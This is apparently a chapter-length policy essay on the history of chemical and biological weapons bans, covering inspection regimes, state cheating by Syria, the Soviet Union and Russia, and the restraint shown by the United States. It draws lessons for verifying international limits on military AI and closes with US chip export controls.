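On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the ban technically allowed this, because the gas did not come from projectiles. Germany wanted a weapon that would win the war, and no government yet knew whether gas could do that.

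The ban failed within nine months of the war's start. Britain made its own gas attack five months after Germany's, and soon both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Breaking the ban gave Germany only a brief advantage, and masks improved almost as quickly as the gases. By the usual estimates, gas injured over a million people and killed about 90,000, or roughly 1% of the war's military dead.

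### A promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of poison gas in war but still let countries make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the agreement would stop binding them if others broke it, so it amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

Italy had ratified the protocol, but it used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed without ratifying, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could do much to retaliate.

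Armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield during the Second World War, although all the main powers had large stocks. Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

Morality had little to do with German restraint, since the Nazis were murdering millions of people with gas in extermination camps. The British were not firmly opposed to using gas either. In 1940 they planned to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on their beaches, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against British cities.

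The same two countries failed to restrain the bombing of cities. At first both bombed only military targets. Then, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre argue that complete bans survive wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because an army can break such rules by accident.

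An accident in December 1943 offers some support for this. In the Italian port of Bari, German bombers sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas injured hundreds of people. The Allies might have blamed a German gas attack, but an American doctor traced the gas to the ship's cargo, and neither side began using gas.

### Iraq's attacks on Iran

Iraq began using mustard gas extensively against Iranian troops in 1983, three years after invading Iran, and added tabun in 1984. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol decades earlier. UN investigators confirmed the attacks in March 1984, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. The United States did not want Iran to win and gave Iraq intelligence even though American officials knew Iraq was using gas.

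Iran handed out masks, sent victims to European hospitals so that the world would see their injuries, and started a chemical weapons programme. It later told international inspectors that it had developed the ability to make the weapons only late in the war and had ended the programme after the ceasefire. American officials accused Iran of using gas, but UN investigators never confirmed the accusation.

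By 1988 Iraqi commanders were combining nerve agents with artillery and tanks in successful offensives. Many residents of Tehran fled Iraqi missiles that spring, partly because they feared the next ones would carry gas. Iran accepted a ceasefire in July. Iraqi gas had killed thousands of Iranians and injured tens of thousands, and in March 1988 it killed up to 5,000 people in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq.

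The Iran-Iraq War is probably the best evidence for the argument that restraint fails when rivals arm. The Geneva Protocol did not stop Iraq from using gas, and Iran suffered badly. But Iran could not have retaliated in kind for most of the war, so its restraint was only partly a choice. Iraq also had more tanks and aircraft, so it is hard to say how much the gas contributed to the outcome.

### How the Convention inspects an industry

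The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The Convention has 193 members. North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if it is meant to kill or harm people, apart from a few permitted uses such as policing. A new poison is therefore illegal as a weapon even if the Convention doesn't list it. To determine which factories to monitor, the Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals form a fourth category.

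| Category | Examples | Civilian use | Plants subject to routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Almost none outside research and medicine | All declared plants | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Those above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Plastics, pesticides | Those making over 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
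| Other chemical plants | Most other organic chemicals | Much of the chemical industry | Those making over 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

Companies declare to their government each year what they make and how much, and the government passes this on to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants with a few days' notice. They look at the equipment, compare the records with the declaration, and may take samples. Singapore Customs tells companies that these inspections are "co-operative events" and do not take an investigative approach.

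Inspection coverage is thin. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention alone declared 679 chemical plants in 2024. At the 2025 rate, inspectors would need more than three years to visit each of those plants once, even if they went to no other country.

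The Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. To protect its security while still allowing inspection, the accused country may cover secret equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in other ways.

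In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of another member suspected of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work.

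The Convention also gives industry a reason to want its government to join, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it for this reason.

### What disarmament cost the United States

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but resumed in 1987, after the Reagan administration argued that the country needed modern ones to deter the Soviet Union. By then, Congress had ordered the army to destroy its older stock. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up all chemical weapons, and the right to retaliate with them, once a global ban took effect.

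When the Senate debated the Convention in April 1997, opponents led by Senator Jesse Helms made much the same argument that people now make about AI. They said countries such as North Korea would not join, others would join and cheat, and only honest countries would disarm. Supporters replied that the United States was already destroying its old weapons, so by staying out it would mainly give up the chance to inspect others. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26.

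According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, the United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia roughly 40,000. Russia reported finishing its destruction in 2017. The United States missed its original deadline by 16 years. It destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, and Biden announced this the same day in *Statement on Completing the Destruction of the United States Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (2023). The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide, all that members had declared by then.

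North Korea did what the opponents predicted. South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated that the North has 2,500–5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, though no inspector has ever checked. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face. The United States and several other governments blamed North Korea.

The United States probably lost little military capability by destroying its chemical weapons. If North Korea attacked with nerve agents, American and South Korean forces could respond with air strikes and missiles, and the United States also has nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons would offer one unusual advantage, since the threat of gas forces enemy troops to wear masks and heavy suits that slow them down. Without that threat, only the defenders have to wear them. Losing that advantage matters, but air power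 can also slow an attacking army, and gas released in Korea could drift onto South Korean civilians. The U.S. Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* described the American stockpile as "obsolete".

South Korea, the country most exposed to North Korean gas, also seems to have given up its chemical weapons. A member that the OPCW does not name finished destroying its stockpile in 2008, and outside experts widely believe it was South Korea.

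No war has tested this judgement in Korea. The closest evidence comes from the Gulf War of 1991. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of severe consequences, and Iraq, which had gassed Iranians for years, did not use gas against the American-led coalition. The United States still had its chemical stockpile, but Iraqi leaders had reason to fear other American weapons more.

### Syria's false declaration

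On 21 August 2013 the Syrian army fired rockets filled with sarin at Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, killing an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal that Russia helped to arrange, Syria joined the Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Most of the stock left the country in 2014, and other countries helped to destroy the chemicals by early 2016.

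Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared all its chemical weapons. It used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States bombed Syrian targets after each attack. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a German think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria. It attributed nearly all of them to the government and found that about 90% came after the Ghouta attack.

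Inspectors suspected early on that the declaration was false. They raised 26 problems with it from 2014 onwards, and 19 were still open in March 2026. But they could not prove what was missing while Assad was in power. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access, and in May 2026 they found undeclared weapons. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany) lists more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

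Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. More than 100 sites may have had links to the programme. The work is difficult even with a cooperative government. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has stopped paying for such searches.

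Members of the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026. Losing those rights was unlikely to deter a government fighting for its survival. The American air strikes did not stop the attacks either.

But the deal removed most of Syria's known chemicals, and most later attacks used chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin. Israel, one of the countries Syria's arsenal was meant to deter, stopped giving its citizens gas masks in 2014. Syria's cheating hurt Syrians most, and Israel apparently felt safer than before the deal despite it.

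### Russia's poisonings and the war in Ukraine

Someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after Russia reported destroying its last declared chemical weapon. British investigators identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russian military intelligence. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical but did not name a culprit. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

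In October 2020 the OPCW confirmed that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a related agent, and 56 members condemned the attack, according to Meduza's *OPCW member countries urge Russia to disclose information on Navalny’s poisoning* (2020). Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that laboratories can also make. Russia denies responsibility for any of these poisonings.

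The Convention covered the unfamiliar poisons more clearly than the Hague declaration covered gas released from cylinders. Using Novichoks to kill was already illegal before members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. The OPCW's head likewise told the five governments that it made no difference whether epibatidine came from a frog or a laboratory. Russia nevertheless faced few consequences for breaking the Convention.

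The OPCW has confirmed the use on the battlefield in Ukraine of CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a weapon of war. Laboratories working for the OPCW (2024) found it in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW (2025) reported CS in other grenades and the ground around them, and a third report followed in June 2025. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that Ukraine counts over 14,000 cases of Russia using munitions filled with riot-control agents or toxic chemicals. It also reports that Western intelligence services think Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them.

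Germany also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking gas that farmers now use to treat soil. *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026) refers to "thousands of cases" involving chloropicrin and riot-control agents. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that the United States made the same accusation in 2024 and imposed sanctions. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

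In its reports on Ukraine, the OPCW does not say who fired the grenades. In 2018 members gave its staff the power to identify attackers in Syria, and in January 2026 those investigators blamed Assad's forces for a 2016 attack on the town of Kafr Zeita. Members have not granted that power for Ukraine, but they have shown their disapproval in other ways. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

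These violations have harmed Ukraine, though much less than artillery and drones have. Nobody has shown that Russia has used nerve agents at the front, so some restraint has survived even in a long and brutal war.

### Taboo, retaliation or low military value

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the physical effects of gas cannot explain why people came to regard it as illegitimate. Diplomats condemned it before any army depended on it, and many officers despised it as a weapon for cowards. Price doubts that fear of retaliation is enough to explain why states refrained from using gas, because the same fear did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities.

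Lamberth and Scharre give more weight to military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet the nuclear powers keep them because they are so useful politically. Gas is much less useful against troops with masks and suits, and the wind can blow it back. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

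| Conflict | Could the other side retaliate with gas? | Was the other side well protected? | Gas used in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | No | Often |
| Japan against China, from 1937 | Hardly | No | Often |
| Germany against the Allies, 1939–45 | Yes | Mostly | Almost never |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Hardly | Partly | Never |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | No | Often |
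| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Syrian government against rebels, 2012–19 | No | No | Often |

Suppose a government gains *v* from a gas attack, expects to lose *r* to retaliation, and loses *m* by breaking the taboo, through shame or lost support. It uses gas if *v* is greater than *r* + *m*. Masks lower *v*, and an enemy with its own gas raises *r*. These two factors alone fit six of the seven cases, but they usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

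The exception is the American war against Japan. By 1945 Japan could hardly have retaliated, gas might have saved American lives in attacks on soldiers dug into caves, and the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. American planners considered using gas on Iwo Jima, but Roosevelt had publicly promised not to use it first, and the United States kept his promise. This is the best evidence for Price's taboo, though the military also had practical reasons for caution, including a shortage of gas munitions in the Pacific.

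Price also points out that governments that use gas usually deny it. Italy, Iraq, Syria and Russia all denied it. Their denials suggest they expected consequences, but those could be sanctions or air strikes as easily as moral disgrace. The taboo probably strengthens restraint where gas is of limited use anyway. It has rarely protected people who had neither masks nor a way to retaliate.

### Which explanations carry over to AI

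The United States could give up gas easily because gas had little military value, which is not true of most military AI. Armies want software that finds targets or plans supplies, and there is no countermeasure like the gas mask that makes such software nearly useless. AI systems that their own commanders cannot control may be an exception. Officers distrusted gas partly because the wind could blow it back on their own men, and they might likewise distrust an AI weapon that picks the wrong targets.

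Fear of retaliation could discourage particular uses of AI, such as an attack on another country's power stations, if the victim could tell who was responsible. But that fear does not stop countries from acquiring a weapon. The powers that held back from using gas in the Second World War had all built up stocks of it, and their restraint depended on those stocks. A government that relied on the same fear to control AI would want powerful AI of its own. The United States could later give up gas without losing its ability to retaliate, because it had stronger weapons. It is much less clear whether it would have a comparable substitute for military AI.

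A taboo needs a line that people can recognise, such as "No gas." Lamberth and Scharre note that "No AI" is not as simple, because people disagree about what counts as AI. They think narrower bans on particular uses are more realistic, and easiest to establish before armies rely on the technology. It is already late to ban software that recommends targets, because the American military relies on Maven.

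The Convention's way of defining weapons by purpose may be more useful. A treaty could ban AI for a particular military purpose without banning the models behind it, just as the Convention bans chlorine as a weapon but not in waterworks. Proving that purpose would be difficult. In November 2025 inspectors in Syria took samples that still showed signs of nerve agents, years after the programme was supposed to have ended. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that if the difference between a legal and an illegal AI system lies in its software, a state could update the software after the inspectors leave.

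## Biological weapons

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or natural poisons to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. A biological laboratory's purpose is even harder to prove than a chemical plant's, because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The treaty that bans these weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect, on a scale no other country has matched.

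### Nixon's decision

The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defences such as vaccines. He did this unilaterally, without waiting for a Soviet promise. The military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), written testimony to Congress by a historian of that programme.

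In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon warned that biological weapons could have "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. His advisers also doubted that they were much use, because germs take days to disable an army and their effect depends on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs on the country, "we'll nuke 'em". Poorer countries might also learn from American research a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

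Nixon also answered the objection that an enemy might ignore "these rational restraints". He said the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. The agencies did so, but learned little. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quotes their verdict that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

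### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then agreed on the wording and dropped Britain's proposed ban on research and its provisions for on-site checks. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

The Convention bans members from developing, making, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Like the later chemical ban, it defines the weapons by purpose, so a member may keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities that suit medicine or defence. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted a ban they could not verify largely because they had already given up the weapons and expected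 to lose little if others cheated.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40–50 research, development and production sites, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by a new organisation called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes the organisation as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover. About half of its staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures.

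Soviet scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to look for microbes that could resist antibiotics, get past vaccines and escape diagnosis. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, although its stocks still consisted of unmodified strains. At least seven or eight factories stood ready for a major war, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

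In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the plant, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons. In the early 1990s Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Tainted meat could not explain the pattern they found, because most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died in villages further along the same line.

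Outsiders learned the size of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director and the former head of one of its largest factories, defected in 1992, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013) on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book.

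American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close its biological weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. That September, Russia promised to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid later opened many of the civilian sites. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed, and Russia has officially gone back to denying that the programme existed.

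### Whether the Soviets thought they were in a race

Soviet leaders may have believed that Nixon was lying. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Officials stopped the deception in mid-1971, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved an expansion of its own programme.

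Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that the deception, a "horrendous mistake," might have reinforced Soviet suspicions. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision. The Central Committee papers he obtained contain no reference to the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and offer little evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

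The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program two years after the United States had stopped its own, so it is hard to treat the expansion as a simple response to an American threat. But Moscow had almost no way to see that the Americans had stopped. Soviet spies never found a secret American weapons laboratory, which a suspicious government could take as a sign that the Americans had hidden it well. Without inspections, the United States could neither prove its restraint nor detect Soviet cheating.

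### Why inspectors would struggle

Kenneth Ward, a former deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks on inspections, explained in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) why inspections could miss a weapons program. A few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and the equipment to make that much might fit in a single room. Nearly all of that equipment has civilian uses. A government would not need to keep a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate factory and produce large amounts within days. Inspectors who visited that factory a month earlier would have found nothing illegal.

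This speed matters a great deal under Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable deal. In the earlier example, state B had a one-in-ten chance of completing the weapon in each round of secret work, and a modest risk of discovery was enough to deter it. If the chance is one in two and the other numbers stay the same, B expects to gain −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.65 from a round of cheating. Even if A detects every unfinished attempt, B can expect to lose at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so no inspection system could make the deal hold.

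If the weapon is worth only half as much to B, however, the expected gain falls to 1.225. B has a 0.5 chance of finishing the weapon, and it loses the benefits of the deal if it finishes or if A catches it first. If A detects unfinished work with probability τ, B's expected loss is 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5τ) × 2, which equals the expected gain when τ is about 0.29. The limited military value of biological weapons may therefore protect the ban more than inspectors could.

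Inspectors can sometimes succeed by tracing supplies, as they did in Iraq. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for four years, although they had far greater powers than any treaty gives. The inspectors traced Iraq's imports and found that it had bought nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain where much of this had gone. In July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents, and after a senior official defected in August, it admitted putting them into weapons.

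### The inspection protocol of 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded the Convention's members to negotiate an additional agreement, called a protocol, on checking compliance. Talks began in 1995. By 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Toth, had a 218-page compromise under which members would declare certain laboratories and factories, receive random visits at some of them, and face investigations if other members suspected them of cheating.

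On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the Biological Weapons Protocol. The State Department's International Information Programs published his full statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). Mahley argued that chemical inspections were a poor model. Factories that make the ingredients of nerve gas handle toxic, corrosive materials and are fairly few and recognisable, whereas the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could be relevant to biological weapons, and the list kept changing.

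Under the draft, countries would have declared only some of their relevant sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. If a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors choose 50 at random each year, a particular site has about a 5% chance of a visit in ten years. A country that was cheating could lower that chance further by using a site it had not declared. Mahley also expected most visits to be in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

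His other objection was the transparency–security trade-off. A drug company's production capacity can reveal how large a market it expects, and its equipment layout can show how it keeps costs down. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme and did not want inspectors to learn what it could and could not protect against. In September 2001 it emerged that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless bacteria, but a foreign inspector might reasonably have questioned its purpose.

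The United States rejected both the draft protocol and any further talks on one, as Rissanen (2001) reported in *United States Rejects Protocol*. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Any participant could block an agreement, and Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of microbes, which could have made small weapons programmes legal. It also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors and prevent investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which would have ruled out two of the main ways outsiders had learned about its own programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken Western export controls.

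Ward had helped represent the United States, so he had an interest in spreading the blame. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, point out that over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had just supported the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. That does not prove they would have agreed to it, because a state can accept a text as a basis and still insist on changes. But by rejecting the text first, the United States spared Russia and Iran from having to reject it.

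Mahley makes a strong case against random visits but a weaker one against the whole protocol, because investigating a strange outbreak does not require a list of every laboratory. An investigation after the Sverdlovsk outbreak might have exposed the Soviet programme a decade earlier, if Moscow had let the investigators in. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiations on the Convention, told Congress that completing the protocol would still improve American security despite its flaws (International Information Programs, 2001).

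### The talks since 2001

Members kept meeting regularly after the collapse but did not resume negotiations on an inspection system. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with verification on its agenda. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

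The Biological Weapons Convention's working group made progress in August 2026 on a body to review scientific developments, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members still disagreed about export controls, as they had in 2001, and had five days of negotiations left before a review conference in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that when members met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned them that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on using AI to develop such weapons as "disconnected from reality".

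### Whether American restraint was a mistake

The Convention did not restrain the Soviet Union. It may not restrain some other members either, since the U.S. State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in the compliance section of its annual report. The department judged that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

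The United States did not resume its offensive programme after Sverdlovsk, Pasechnik's defection or Yeltsin's admission. Russia has often accused the United States of hiding such a programme, but has not produced convincing evidence. In this case a major power held back for more than half a century, even though it knew for much of that time that its main rival had cheated.

Critics and defenders dispute whether the United States was worse off for giving up its biological weapons. Critics can point out that for nearly 20 years the Soviet Union prepared weapons that NATO did not know how to detect or treat. Research on offensive weapons might have warned American doctors what to expect, and the treaty may have made officials complacent. Soviet bombers carrying these weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the likely targets were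 Europe, NATO forces there and China. American allies and troops therefore bore most of the risk.

Defenders of Nixon's decision reply that the treaty allowed vaccines, masks and better intelligence, which would have helped, whereas an American stockpile would not have cured anyone. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. An American programme might also have made the Soviet one more dangerous, because Soviet scientists learned a great deal from American work. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had roots in the earlier American programme, and one of the small Soviet bombs closely resembled a declassified American design.

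The defenders have the better argument, at least if the alternative was an arms race in which both sides made these weapons. The United States lost little that it would have wanted to use. But the war the Soviet factories were built for never happened, so nobody knows whether the nuclear threat would have protected Europe.

### How far AI shares the problem

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this history that an international agreement on AI would need effective verification. The example of the Russian military laboratories suggests that it would also need governments to grant the access they promise.

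AI shares most of the features that made biological weapons hard to check. Companies and armies use the same equipment, firms guard their methods, and defensive research can look much like offensive research. But training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, currently requires much more than a single room of equipment.

| | Making a biological weapon | Training a frontier AI model | Using a trained model |
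|---|---|---|---|
| Space needed | Perhaps one room | One or more large data centres | From a laptop to a data centre |
| Signs visible from outside | Few | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Often none |
| Equipment shared with civilians | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Time to switch from civilian work | Days | Little or none, as the same model may serve both | Minutes for office tasks, longer for weapons |

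Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors might also trace the specialised chips, as they traced the nutrients Iraq bought to grow bacteria. Limits on training AI models are therefore easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, at least while the best models need so many chips.

Once an AI model exists, it resembles a culture of bacteria in how easily it can be reproduced. A small sample of bacteria can be enough to grow more, and someone with a copy of a model does not need to repeat the training. Copying a file is even easier than growing microbes, although running many copies of a large model still takes a lot of chips. A limit introduced after a dangerous model had spread would have to control how people used it, which satellites can't see.

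As with gas, the United States could accept the risk of cheating because it had stronger weapons. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI would find that risk much harder to accept.

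## Denying AI to rivals through chip controls, and what North Korea and Iran have

A state that doubts its rival's promises can try to keep the technology from it instead. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, while American companies have kept developing AI as fast as before. How much such controls can achieve depends on what the rival wants to do, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, while a drone needs only one to steer itself into a tank.

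### Three tiers of military AI

Training a frontier model needs the most compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's main AI chip. Training took 30.8 million chip-hours, or about 80 days with all the chips running. At $25,000–30,000 each, the chips alone cost at least $400 million. American companies have since built much larger clusters, so this figure is low for today's frontier.

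Running someone else's model costs far less than training one. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If each parameter takes half a byte, the model fills 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so 11 chips could just hold it. In practice an operator would use two eight-chip servers, which together cost roughly $600,000.

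Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so it runs faster than its size suggests. People without chips can pay Moonshot to run it, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Smaller models fit on a gaming graphics card that costs about $2,000. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's work on the subject, includes an August 2025 finding that models of this size match the performance of frontier models within a year.

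Narrow AI does one job, such as keeping a drone's camera locked on a vehicle after jamming has cut the pilot's link. It needs no language model or internet connection. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a palm-sized computer board, went on sale for $249 in December 2024.

| Tier | Hardware | Rough cost | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 16,000 data-centre chips in 2024, more now | $400 million or more | Making a new general-purpose model for planning or cyberattacks |
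| Running an open-weight model | 16 data-centre chips for the largest, one graphics card for small ones | $600,000, or $2,000 | Finding software flaws, writing deceptive messages |
| Narrow AI | One small board | $250 | Guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight |

### How the chip controls work

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but the US also claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of them too. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

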